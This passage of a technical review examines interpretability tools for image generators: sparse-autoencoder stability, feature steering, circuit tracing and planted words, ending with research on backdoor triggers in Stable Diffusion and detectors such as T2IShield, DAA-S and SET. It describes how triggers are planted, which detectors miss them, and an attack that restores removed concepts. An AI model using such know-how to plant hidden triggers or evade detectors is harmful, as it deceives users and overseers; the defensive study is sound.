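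Stability also depends on the type of SAE and on k, the number of features active at once. Both teams found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3 per cent of an L1 dictionary was unstable, but it explained less of the variance than TopK did (83 per cent compared with 89 per cent). Raising k made TopK dictionaries less stable in both studies. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much sharper drop, from about 64 per cent stable features at k = 64 to 56 per cent at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

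This could matter for image models, because the SDXL Turbo dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues consider their best use k = 160. If stability falls in the same way there, these dictionaries may have less reproducible features than those with k = 10, even though they reconstruct activations better.

I would not assume that the percentages carry over from text to images.

 

There is much less evidence for image generators. Xu and colleagues used one training seed for each SAE, and neither Shabalin and colleagues nor *TIDE* reports retraining an SAE with another seed. The closest work that Gerasimov and colleagues cite is by Fel and colleagues (2025), who made SAEs more stable by tying their directions to examples in the data, but they studied large vision models that recognise images instead of generating them. Surkov and colleagues and Goodfire each trained an SAE on the same block of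 SDXL Turbo, so a first step would be to match features between the two SAEs, although one has twice as many features as the other.

An outsider with only one dictionary may still be able to estimate which features are reliable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from a single training run to predict which features would reappear. The predictions scored 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

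### Untrained networks and random directions

A more basic check is to train an SAE on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models.

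In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. An untrained network's activations still depend on which word it received, and a feature active only for "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE. In a test that changes features to edit facts, such as which country Paris is in, restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and unrestricted SAEs scored 0.72. With tens of thousands of directions, some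 will lie near a given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions, while the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. This is somewhat reassuring for image models, since Surkov and colleagues, Shabalin and colleagues and *TIDE* all use TopK, but even TopK missed more than half of the directions. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

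Retraining SAEs with new seeds can reveal a problem that is missed by scoring feature descriptions alone. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the descriptions could still score well, but a much smaller share of the features was stable across seeds.

Shabalin and colleagues raise the same concern about their own feature descriptions for FLUX, which might reflect simple properties such as colour, and leave this to future work. A suitable control would be to randomise FLUX's weights, pass photographs with a little noise through the network, train an SAE on the activations, and have Gemini describe its features. Features for blue patches might well still appear, since colour is already in the input, but features for hats would be harder to explain without FLUX's training.

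### Why unstable features can still be useful

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a complete list of the features the model uses. A direction that reliably adds feathers to a picture still does so even if another SAE fails to find it. That effect has to be tested directly, however, because a feature that is easy to interpret may not steer the model well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE was and how well it steered the model, across 90 language-model SAEs.

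Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason not to dismiss unstable features. Individual unstable features rarely reappear from one SAE to another, but together they span much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. For example, if a model represents birds of many shapes in one region, one SAE might divide that region into small and large birds, and another into perching and wading birds. None of the four features would have a match in the other SAE, but all of them would describe birds that the model represents.

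A test on artificial data supports this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 80 independent directions and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a direction found in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing with another seed. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in real models.

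In GPT-2, removing stable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance, but the method requires training many SAEs first.

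### When a feature belongs to one dictionary

"The model has a feature for birds" can mean that the model's activations track birds, or that one SAE assigned a direction to them. A single SAE is direct evidence only for the second. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features persist across seeds. They advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and to publish the features' stability along with the reconstruction error.

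Repeating the comparison between an invented word and "bird" with several SAEs makes it less dependent on any one dictionary. Suppose that "apoploe" and "bird" share 12 of their 20 strongest features at FLUX's first step, while random strings share an average of 3 with "bird". If SAEs trained with four other seeds show a similar gap, the similarity probably comes from FLUX's activations, even if no single feature recurs across the dictionaries.

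A feature specific to the invented word would be harder to trust. In GPT-2, unstable features were active at 0.18 per cent of positions on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. A feature for "snudgeoid" would presumably be active even less often. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned parts of words more often (39 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones). Features for fragments such as "apo" and "plo" could test the word-piece explanation, but if text encoders behave like GPT-2, these features may be among the least likely to reappear in a second SAE.

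## Steering experiments: adding and removing features during generation

An active "bird" feature in the SAE shows that the model's activations contain a pattern associated with birds, but the model may not use that pattern to draw the bird. In steering experiments, researchers test whether it does by adding the feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it during generation, then checking whether birds appear or disappear.

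### Features that detect and features that cause

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that researchers add when they steer. Most features are named after the images that activate them, so their names describe what the encoder responds to and may not predict the effect of steering. For example, a feature could be active for every bird because it responds to feathers against the sky, but adding its direction might produce only a soft grey texture, or the later blocks might not respond to it at all.

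Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two properties separately in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They sampled 100 features from every layer and listed the 20 output tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the top token on the list rose in the model's predictions.

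High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, but few features scored high on both. A feature for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet steering with it at the right strength made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Someone choosing features by what activates them would have picked the "primary" feature and missed the one for hair. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that activation statistics alone are a suboptimal way to choose language-model features for steering.

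The same gap exists in SDXL Turbo. Most of the mid.0 features that Surkov and colleagues examined are easy to name from the images that activate them, but changing their strength has very subtle effects. Features in down.2.1, by contrast, produce roughly what they detect, on average. Surkov and colleagues tested this by giving the model an empty prompt and switching off every feature in the block except one. The resulting images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, close to the 0.21 for images that activate the feature. GPT-4o had written the captions without seeing the steered images.

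### How to steer with a feature

Surkov and colleagues steer by changing a block's contribution to the residual stream:

ΔD′ = ΔD + A · f

Here ΔD is the block's update at one image position, f is the feature's direction, and A is a number that can vary by position. Usually A = αM, where M is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it, and α is the strength. A negative α subtracts the feature. In the earlier example with two neurons, "fence" was (1, 0) and "bird" was (0.6, 0.8). Adding "bird" with a strength of 5 to an update of (1, 0) gives (4, 4). This raises the SAE's score for "bird" at that position from 0.6 to 5.6, above the score of 4 for "fence".

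A can also be proportional to the feature's existing strength at each position, which amplifies or weakens the feature only where it is already active. In both cases the researchers add the direction to the original update instead of replacing the update with an SAE reconstruction, so the part the SAE can't reconstruct remains.

The effect can spread beyond the chosen region. When Surkov and colleagues amplified features of up.0.1, the colours changed by an average of 98.9 out of a possible 765 where the feature was active and by 34.7 elsewhere. For down.2.1, the changes were 128.9 and 105.6. (The caption of their table swaps the two regions, but the text supports this reading.) A down.2.1 feature that appears to add a bird may therefore rearrange much of the picture as well.

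With classifier-free guidance, researchers also have to choose whether to add the feature to the pass with the prompt, the pass with an empty prompt, or both. Suppose that adding a feature shifts either prediction by the same amount, δ. The formula for guidance then gives these shifts in the final prediction:

| How the feature enters | Shift | With s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to both passes | δ | δ |
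| Added to the prompt pass only | sδ | 7.5δ |
| Added to the prompt pass, subtracted from the empty pass | (2s − 1)δ | 14δ |

If the feature is added to both passes, it cancels out of the difference that guidance amplifies. A real network won't shift both predictions equally, but the result in SDXL is consistent with this cancellation. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature for tiger texture to both passes, no texture appeared, even at twice the strength they used elsewhere. Adding it to the prompt pass alone produced the texture, and adding it there while subtracting it from the empty pass worked best.

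In SDXL, steering through all 25 denoising steps changed the picture a great deal, while starting later preserved more of the original image. Features in up.0.1 began to take effect later than those in down.2.1.

### Moving features from one generation to another

Examples of successful steering are easy to select by hand. To measure the effects more systematically, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that transfers features between two generations:

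1. Take two prompts that differ in one visual respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig", and generate both pictures from the same noise.
2. Have a segmentation program outline the bunny and the pig.
3. Calculate each feature's share of the total feature strength inside each outline, and rank the features by the pig's share minus the bunny's.
4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

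The prompts come from PIEBench, an image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each of nine kinds of edit and dropped those where a picture lacked something relevant or the outline was wrong. That left 36 examples for changing an object, 27 for adding one, 43 for deleting one, 21 for changing content, 20 for pose, 30 for colour, 26 for material, 46 for background and 47 for style. SDXL Turbo could therefore already draw both pictures in every remaining example.

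They used LPIPS distance to measure how much each edited picture differed from the original, and CLIP similarity to measure how well it matched the edited prompt. A good edit raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS distance small. They varied the strength and the number of transferred features to obtain a curve for each method and kind of edit.

The comparison methods were transferring neurons and plain activation steering. Activation steering adds the block's entire update from inside the pig's outline and subtracts the entire update from inside the bunny's. For a given LPIPS distance, SAE features achieved higher CLIP similarity than both alternatives in every category except deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture.

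Surkov and colleagues nevertheless call the plain method "highly effective". As they transfer more SAE features at a strength of 1, the result approaches plain steering, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is that researchers can transfer only part of the difference and see which part. Someone who only wants to know whether the activations for "bird" can replace those for "apoploe" could transfer the activations whole and avoid relying on a particular dictionary.

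In RIEBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier, few of the selected features came from down.2.1, even though adding that block's features by hand had strong effects. For edits to objects, content and pose, most came from up.0.0. This may be because the ranking finds only features that differ between the two pictures. The pictures share their noise and most of their prompt, so their composition, which down.2.1 seems to set, probably differs little. How often the ranking selects a block's features therefore does not measure how strongly the block affects the picture.

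Language-model researchers also disagree about whether SAEs beat simpler steering methods. *AxBench* (2025) scored steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following instructions and including a given concept. In one layer of Gemma 2, SAE steering scored 0.191, adding the average difference between two sets of activations scored 0.322, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075. Arad and colleagues raised the SAE score to 0.546 by dropping features with low output scores. The filter accounts for less than a doubling, since their own run without it scored 0.293, although they describe the improvement as nearly threefold. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected features with labelled data and came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though not to prompting. Prompting isn't a real alternative for studying an invented word, because the aim is to find out how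 the model responds to the prompt it already has.

### Finding one feature from a text query

RIEBench can select features only after the model has generated the edited scene. In *D-Scope*, Xu and colleagues start from a text query instead. For each feature, they collect the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image, and convert them into vectors with SigLIP 2, which, like CLIP, places images and text in one space. They average these vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the feature whose average is closest to the query. The query "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses of any colour, so a second version, contrastive retrieval, first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress".

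Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, made from 100 target properties with ten starting prompts each. The targets cover colour, material, texture, local appearance (such as curly hair) and state or shape (such as an open umbrella). Half the starting prompts leave the property open, and half specify a competing one, such as a green dress when the target is red. They added a single feature's direction inside the object's outline at every denoising step. The score was the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between that part of the picture and the query.

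The main comparison is with a method that generates a second picture from the target prompt, subtracts the original object's average activation from the target object's, and steers with the difference. The table gives the gain from contrastive retrieval as a percentage of this method's gain.

| Generator | Best dictionary | Average of 15 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 78% | 69% |
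| SANA, the slower model behind SANA-Sprint | 86% | 82% |

A single feature therefore produced most of the measured effect of a full activation difference. For each case and seed, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the picture with the highest score. The method with access to the target got the same ten attempts, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the absolute gains are higher than a user with one fixed strength would get. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 to choose the feature, pick the best strength and score the result, so any quirk in how it matches pictures to text would help at all three stages. The results include no comparison with a random direction, which might well produce a gain too with ten attempts per case.

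Contrastive retrieval gave larger gains than the direct query for every dictionary. On average, the gains were 40 per cent larger for SANA-Sprint, 11 per cent larger for Nitro and 44 per cent larger for SANA. But it didn't consistently reduce changes outside the object, and with SANA those changes increased for all 15 dictionaries. Xu and colleagues suggest that retrieval depends on what activates a feature, whereas side effects depend on what its direction adds to the model.

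### Removing a concept

Subtracting a feature can show whether the model needs it for a particular picture. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) subtracted features to stop a model from generating unwanted styles and objects. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, on two blocks in the upsampling half of Stable Diffusion 1.5. To find the features for a concept, they compared each feature's share of the total activation in pictures with and without the concept. They needed only about two features per object on average.

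During generation, one steering method changes a selected feature only where its strength is above its average. It multiplies that strength by a negative number and by the feature's average strength for the concept. With a multiplier of −1 and a concept average of 2, for example, a strength of 3 becomes −6. This pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of only switching the feature off.

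Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, and used classifiers to check which of these still appeared in the pictures.

| What they removed | Target no longer recognised | Others of the same kind still recognised | Other kind still recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |

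"Other kind" means objects when they removed a style, and styles when they removed an object. The best competing method averaged 91.2 per cent for styles and 94.3 per cent for objects, so SAeUron was clearly ahead only for styles. The conditions were favourable, because Cywiński and Deja trained the SAEs on pictures of the benchmark's own styles and objects and tuned the settings separately for each object. The method was less accurate for concepts missing from the SAE's training pictures. The removal measure is also lenient, because a badly distorted cat counts as removed if the classifier no longer labels it as a cat.

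Xu and colleagues applied a similar method to ten styles in their two fast generators, using dictionaries trained on general captions and one feature per style. As a control, they also suppressed the feature for a different style. The target style disappeared in 53.8 per cent of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0 per cent of Nitro's when its own feature was suppressed, compared with 3.5 and 1.2 per cent for the mismatched feature. The effect is therefore specific to the chosen feature, though far from complete. These figures are for each generator's best dictionary among those that left other styles and objects at least 90 per cent recognisable.

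Cywiński and Deja also tried to bring removed concepts back with an attack that searches for five tokens to put in front of the prompt. The attack greatly weakened competing methods but had little effect on SAeUron. This result is relevant to Daras and Dimakis's warning that invented words could get past a prompt filter, because SAeUron acts on the picture in progress and doesn't depend on recognising the words in the prompt.

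That strength makes these features less useful for testing the vocabulary claim. They respond to the picture rather than the word, so subtracting them would probably remove the bird whatever the prompt was.

### Tracing a chain of features from the prompt

Connecting a bird in the picture to a word in the prompt requires features on the text side as well. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) provides these for FLUX-schnell using transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but instead of rebuilding activations at one place, it predicts the output of an MLP, a small network inside each block, from its input. Because this models how the MLP transforms activations, researchers can follow one feature's influence on another. In the blocks studied, FLUX has separate MLPs for text and image tokens, and each has its own transcoder.

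To trace the causes of a feature, they run the model on one prompt and hold the attention weights and a few other quantities fixed at one denoising step. The feature's score then becomes a sum of contributions, and an earlier feature contributes

z · (g · f)

where z is the earlier feature's strength, f its direction, and g a vector that gives the effect of small changes at that point on the later feature. A strength of 2 and a product g · f of 0.5 contribute 1, while a negative product means that the earlier feature holds the later one down. Repeating this for the largest contributors gives a graph that can lead back to the prompt's tokens.

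The graph is only a hypothesis. Mazur and colleagues test it by multiplying the strengths of chosen features, often by a large negative number. In the experiments below, annotators compared pictures without knowing which treatment each had received.

Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures. The same change during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. This agrees with the evidence from Stable Diffusion that the prompt has most of its effect early.

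The experiment on "bat" compared features active on the words "baseball bat" with features from the graph that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the features for the words themselves replaced or removed the object in 45.8 per cent of pictures. Suppressing the related features did so in only 6.3 per cent, but in 87.5 per cent it left an object of the right shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat. A word's effect can thus depend on features that are not active on the word itself, and someone looking only at the most active features for "apoploe" would miss such features.

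A graph can also show one feature suppressing others. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature, active on "dog", that seemed to suppress cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features alone did so once. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures. However, the combined test suppressed the dog features less strongly than the test that suppressed them alone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the text feature.

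Their most careful comparison uses objects that FLUX tends to draw in red even when the prompt asks for another colour, as in "a white stop sign". They suppressed an image feature for red, either alone or with three text features chosen by different rules. Each row covers eight prompts, with 30 seeds per prompt.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
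| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With the three that stand out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant, so its main advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects. Even that difference depends heavily on one prompt, "A blue strawberry on a white plate", which lost its strawberry with all 30 seeds and accounts for 30 of the 33 destroyed objects in the last row. In FLUX-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the graph's features beat co-activation on both measures, according to labels from a vision-language model.

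The clearest case in an image generator of features with similar activity but different effects is a pair active on reflections in water and mirrors, one in layer 11 and the other in layer 12. In the graph, the layer-11 feature was the main source of the layer-12 feature. Suppressing the layer-11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 pictures, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the layer-12 feature did so in 48 pictures, but the water or mirror stayed intact in only 18. As a control, suppressing two minor layer-11 sources changed none of 85 pictures, so the strength of the intervention alone doesn't explain the result. A researcher with only the activation maps would have had no reason to choose one reflection feature over the other.

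Mazur and colleagues found these cases by inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the results show that tracing can find such cases but don't measure how often it succeeds. For image-side features, earlier features in a finished graph account for only 46 per cent of the score on average, and error terms account for another 30 per cent. A graph that traced a bird feature back to the tokens of "apoploe" would be a good guide to which features to suppress next, but a graph without such a path would not rule one out.

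## Tests on words whose meaning was put there by training

Planted words are words that someone has trained the model to link to a particular picture, so researchers can check a tool's reading of them against a known answer. They have no such answer for an invented word like "apoploe", even when a heat map or a graph of features suggests that it means bird. If a tool misses the meaning of a planted word, its failure to find a meaning for an invented word is weak evidence that none exists.

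### Textual Inversion

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, taught a diffusion model new words from three to five pictures each. Their method, Textual Inversion, leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. Choose a placeholder, written S*, and give it a vector in the text encoder's table. The vector starts as a copy of the one for a rough description, such as "cat".
2. Put the placeholder into neutral prompts such as "A photo of S*".
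3. Add noise to one of the pictures and have the model predict the noise, as in ordinary training.
4. Adjust only the vector for S* to reduce the error, and repeat for about 5,000 steps.

Gal and colleagues describe Textual Inversion as expanding a frozen model's vocabulary. The new word works in other prompts, such as "an oil painting of S*", and a bowl learned this way could be shown holding food. The model could therefore already draw the object when given a suitable vector, although no existing word had that vector. An invented word might also have a vector that produces something specific, but only by accident, whereas Textual Inversion finds its vector through thousands of optimization steps.

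### DreamBooth and the problem of a blank word

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, use an existing token and change the network instead. They take three to five pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, label them "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token, and train the model on them for about 1,000 steps. The word "dog" lets the model use what it already knows about dogs. They also train the model on pictures of ordinary dogs that it generated itself, so that "dog" alone doesn't come to mean that one animal. Some newer methods, such as PhotoMaker and InstantID, need no training for each subject, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). They therefore leave no planted word to test.

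Ruiz and colleagues needed a word with as little existing meaning as possible. They warn against random strings such as "xxy5syt00", because the tokenizer may split them into single letters, which have strong associations in the model. They often found these strings just as unsuitable as common English words. They give no figures, but their experience supports the idea that an invented word inherits associations from its pieces.

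Even a rare token may already carry meaning. An early public version of DreamBooth used "sks", according to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024). *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) dropped such tokens because they carry unwanted meanings. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) counted how often each of 49,408 tokens appeared in 200,000 captions, then picked one that occurred about five to ten times and wasn't part of another token. The same count could supply control words for a test of "apoploe".

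Textual Inversion puts all of a word's new meaning in one vector at the input to the text encoder, while DreamBooth puts much of it in the U-Net. In *AttnDreamBooth* (2024), researchers trained a word's vector and the U-Net together, and the vector hardly changed (its cosine similarity to the starting value averaged about 0.9997). When they used the new vector with the original U-Net, the pictures were much like those from before training. Comparing only text vectors would therefore have missed almost all of the meaning added by training.

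### What the maps of these words look like

*AttnDreamBooth* used DAAM to make heat maps for both kinds of word. A Textual Inversion word tended to dominate the picture, and the maps for other words, such as "drawing", fell on the wrong regions. A DreamBooth word tended to have too little effect, so the picture mostly followed the rest of the prompt.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, show a more extreme case. The map for a Textual Inversion word for a dog spread across the whole image, and the image didn't reflect the rest of the prompt. They attribute this to the word's keys, so they give a new word the keys of its category and learn only its values, which carry the content. For example, a word for a teddy bear named Hugsy gets the keys of "teddy" but its own values. Its map should therefore look much like the map for "teddy",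 and a heat map can't show that the word produces one particular bear.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined a word planted with DreamBooth in Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing how strongly each neuron in two layers activated for prompts with and without the word. The differences were spread fairly evenly over the neurons and grew as generation went on, so no small group of neurons seemed to be responsible for the word. A DreamBooth word would be a good test case for an SAE, which is designed for information spread over many neurons.

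### Trigger words and maps that become alike

Security researchers study triggers, which are words that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker trains the model to produce a chosen image when a prompt contains the trigger and to work normally otherwise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger can make the maps of all the tokens in a Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompt look alike. In an ordinary prompt, each token's map has its own shape. The researchers suggest that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its own content.

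Their simpler detector measures how far the maps are from their average:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average map. For example, with two tokens and a two-pixel image, if the maps are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), the average is (0.25, 0.25) and F is about 0.21. If both maps are (0.4, 0.1), F is 0. On real maps, which have a different scale, the detector flags a prompt when F is below 2.5. A second detector uses a trained classifier and the covariance between maps, which captures finer patterns.

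Wang and colleagues tested both on 3,000 prompts with triggers and 3,000 without, using triggers that were not in the training set. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) and recall (the share of triggers caught). The simple detector had an average F1 of 86.5 per cent, and the classifier 88.9 per cent.

The averages hide a difference between links in the text encoder, where the simple detector scored 95.0 per cent, and links in the U-Net, where it scored 78.0 per cent. It caught nearly all the U-Net triggers, but its precision was only 66.1 per cent. If that part of the test had equal numbers of prompts with and without triggers, the detector must have flagged about half of the harmless ones. The gap was smaller for the classifier, which scored 90.8 per cent for the text encoder and about 87 per cent for the U-Net. When it was trained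 only on U-Net triggers, however, its score on text-encoder triggers fell to 79.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues searched for the trigger within a flagged prompt by generating an image from each half, keeping the half that still gave the same picture, and repeating. This method scored 86.4 per cent. They then edited the model so that the trigger had no more effect than an empty prompt. Editing the text encoder reduced the triggers' success rate from 97 to 1 per cent, even though half of the links were in the U-Net. The U-Net receives a word only through the text encoder's vectors, so removing a word's effect by changing its text vector doesn't show that the meaning was stored there.

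### Triggers that leave the maps distinct

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, confirmed that the maps become alike for the two kinds of trigger in T2IShield's tests, but not for triggers made with Textual Inversion. In one example, "beautiful car" produces an image of a chow chow dog. Each token's map still covered the correct region. The researchers judged this by eye and reported no detection rate, but a detector that relies on similar maps would probably miss such triggers.

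The text vectors did reveal the link. Chew and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions and found that "beautiful car" was near phrases such as "beautiful automobile" before training and near "chow chow" afterwards. Such a plot can distort distances, so measuring the distances between the full vectors would be better evidence. Still, Daras and Dimakis predicted this kind of result for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and "bird", and it shows that comparing text vectors can expose a planted meaning that attention maps miss.

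Chew and colleagues' orderly maps seem to conflict with the stray maps that both *AttnDreamBooth* and Tewel and colleagues found for Textual Inversion. The amount of training may explain the difference, since *AttnDreamBooth* reports that the new word fits in well with other words early in training but overwhelms them after many more steps.

Where the link is stored can't be the only thing that matters, because triggers also differ in how much of the prompt they override. Lin and colleagues found similar maps for a trigger that calls up one fixed image, but distinct maps for one that only replaces a dog with a cat, although the U-Net stores both links. They also measured how much of a prompt the image still reflects when different planted words turn a dog into a cat, using GPT-4o to judge whether the cat appeared and whether the rest of the picture matched the prompt.

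| Where the link is | Cat appeared | Other details preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| One learned vector (Textual Inversion) | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Network trained with DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| The U-Net's cross-attention layers | 61.1% | 85.3% |

The middle rows match what *AttnDreamBooth* found by eye, that Textual Inversion words dominate and DreamBooth words are easily overlooked. The outer rows fit the idea that maps become alike when a trigger overrides the rest of the prompt. Textual Inversion fits this idea less well, because Chew and colleagues saw orderly maps even though it preserved under a third of the other details. Their example prompt, "a photo of beautiful car", has little else to preserve, so longer prompts might give a different result.

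### Following the maps over time, and rescaling attention

Later detectors look for other signs of a trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, follow the end marker's map through the early denoising steps. In ordinary prompts, this map tends to change faster than the average map of the other tokens. In prompts with triggers, it tends to change more slowly. The basic score adds up, over a few steps,

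‖change in the end marker's map‖ − average ‖change in another token's map‖

and flags the prompt if the total is low. The stronger version, DAA-S, also takes into account how the maps influence one another. It needs only the first six of 50 steps, so it can flag a prompt before the picture is finished.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SET, a method that alters the attention instead of only observing it. SET multiplies the attention scores by a number λ before the softmax and measures how much the layer's output changes. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 normally give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With λ = 0.2 the weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and with λ = 7 the largest exceeds 0.99. SET records the output changes for five values of λ over the first five steps. It learns their normal range from 1,000 ordinary prompts and flags any prompt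 that falls outside it, so it needs no examples of triggers.

Both teams tested five kinds of trigger on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance, in per cent, that a detector rates a randomly chosen prompt with a trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50. "Similar maps" is T2IShield's simpler detector.

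| Where the link is, and what sets it off | Similar maps, 2025 test | DAA-S, 2025 test | Similar maps, 2026 test | DAA-S, 2026 test | SET, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, a character | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Add-on to the U-Net, a word | 88.9 | 99.5 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| U-Net's cross-attention, a phrase | 57.1 | 80.2 | 36.3 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
| Whole model, a phrase | 59.9 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
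| Text encoder, sentence structure | 94.1 | 97.5 | 40.9 | 78.3 | 92.9 |
| Average | 80.0 | 87.7 | 64.5 | 86.0 | 95.1 |

SET has the best average, but the same detector can score very differently in the two tests. DAA-S scored 61.3 for whole-model links in its developers' test and 97.3 in the other. For sentence structure, it scored higher in its developers' test. The teams used different prompts. In Li and colleagues' test of links in the cross-attention layers, all the prompts with triggers mentioned cats, while the ordinary prompts came from a general collection, so a detector could have raised its score by recognising cats. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the same prompts with and without the trigger.

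A detector with a high AUC can still make poor yes-or-no decisions if its cut-off is in the wrong place. In the 2025 test, T2IShield's simpler detector had an AUC of 94.1 on sentence structure but an F1 below 1 per cent, so the maps evidently contained the information but the fixed cut-off was badly placed. DAA-S had an average F1 of 79.5 per cent in its own test. SET's accuracy averaged 84.8 per cent, but was only about 65 per cent for cross-attention links and sentence structure.

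In Li and colleagues' test, T2IShield's classifier had an AUC of 5.5 when the trigger was a sentence structure, which means it nearly always rated the ordinary prompt as more suspicious. Reversing its ratings would have given 94.5, so the classifier still separated the two kinds of prompt. A tool calibrated on one kind of planted word can therefore rank prompts containing another kind in the wrong order. Neither team included Textual Inversion triggers, so these scores don't show whether the newer detectors would catch the kind that left Chew and colleagues' maps distinct.

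### How an invented word differs from a planted one

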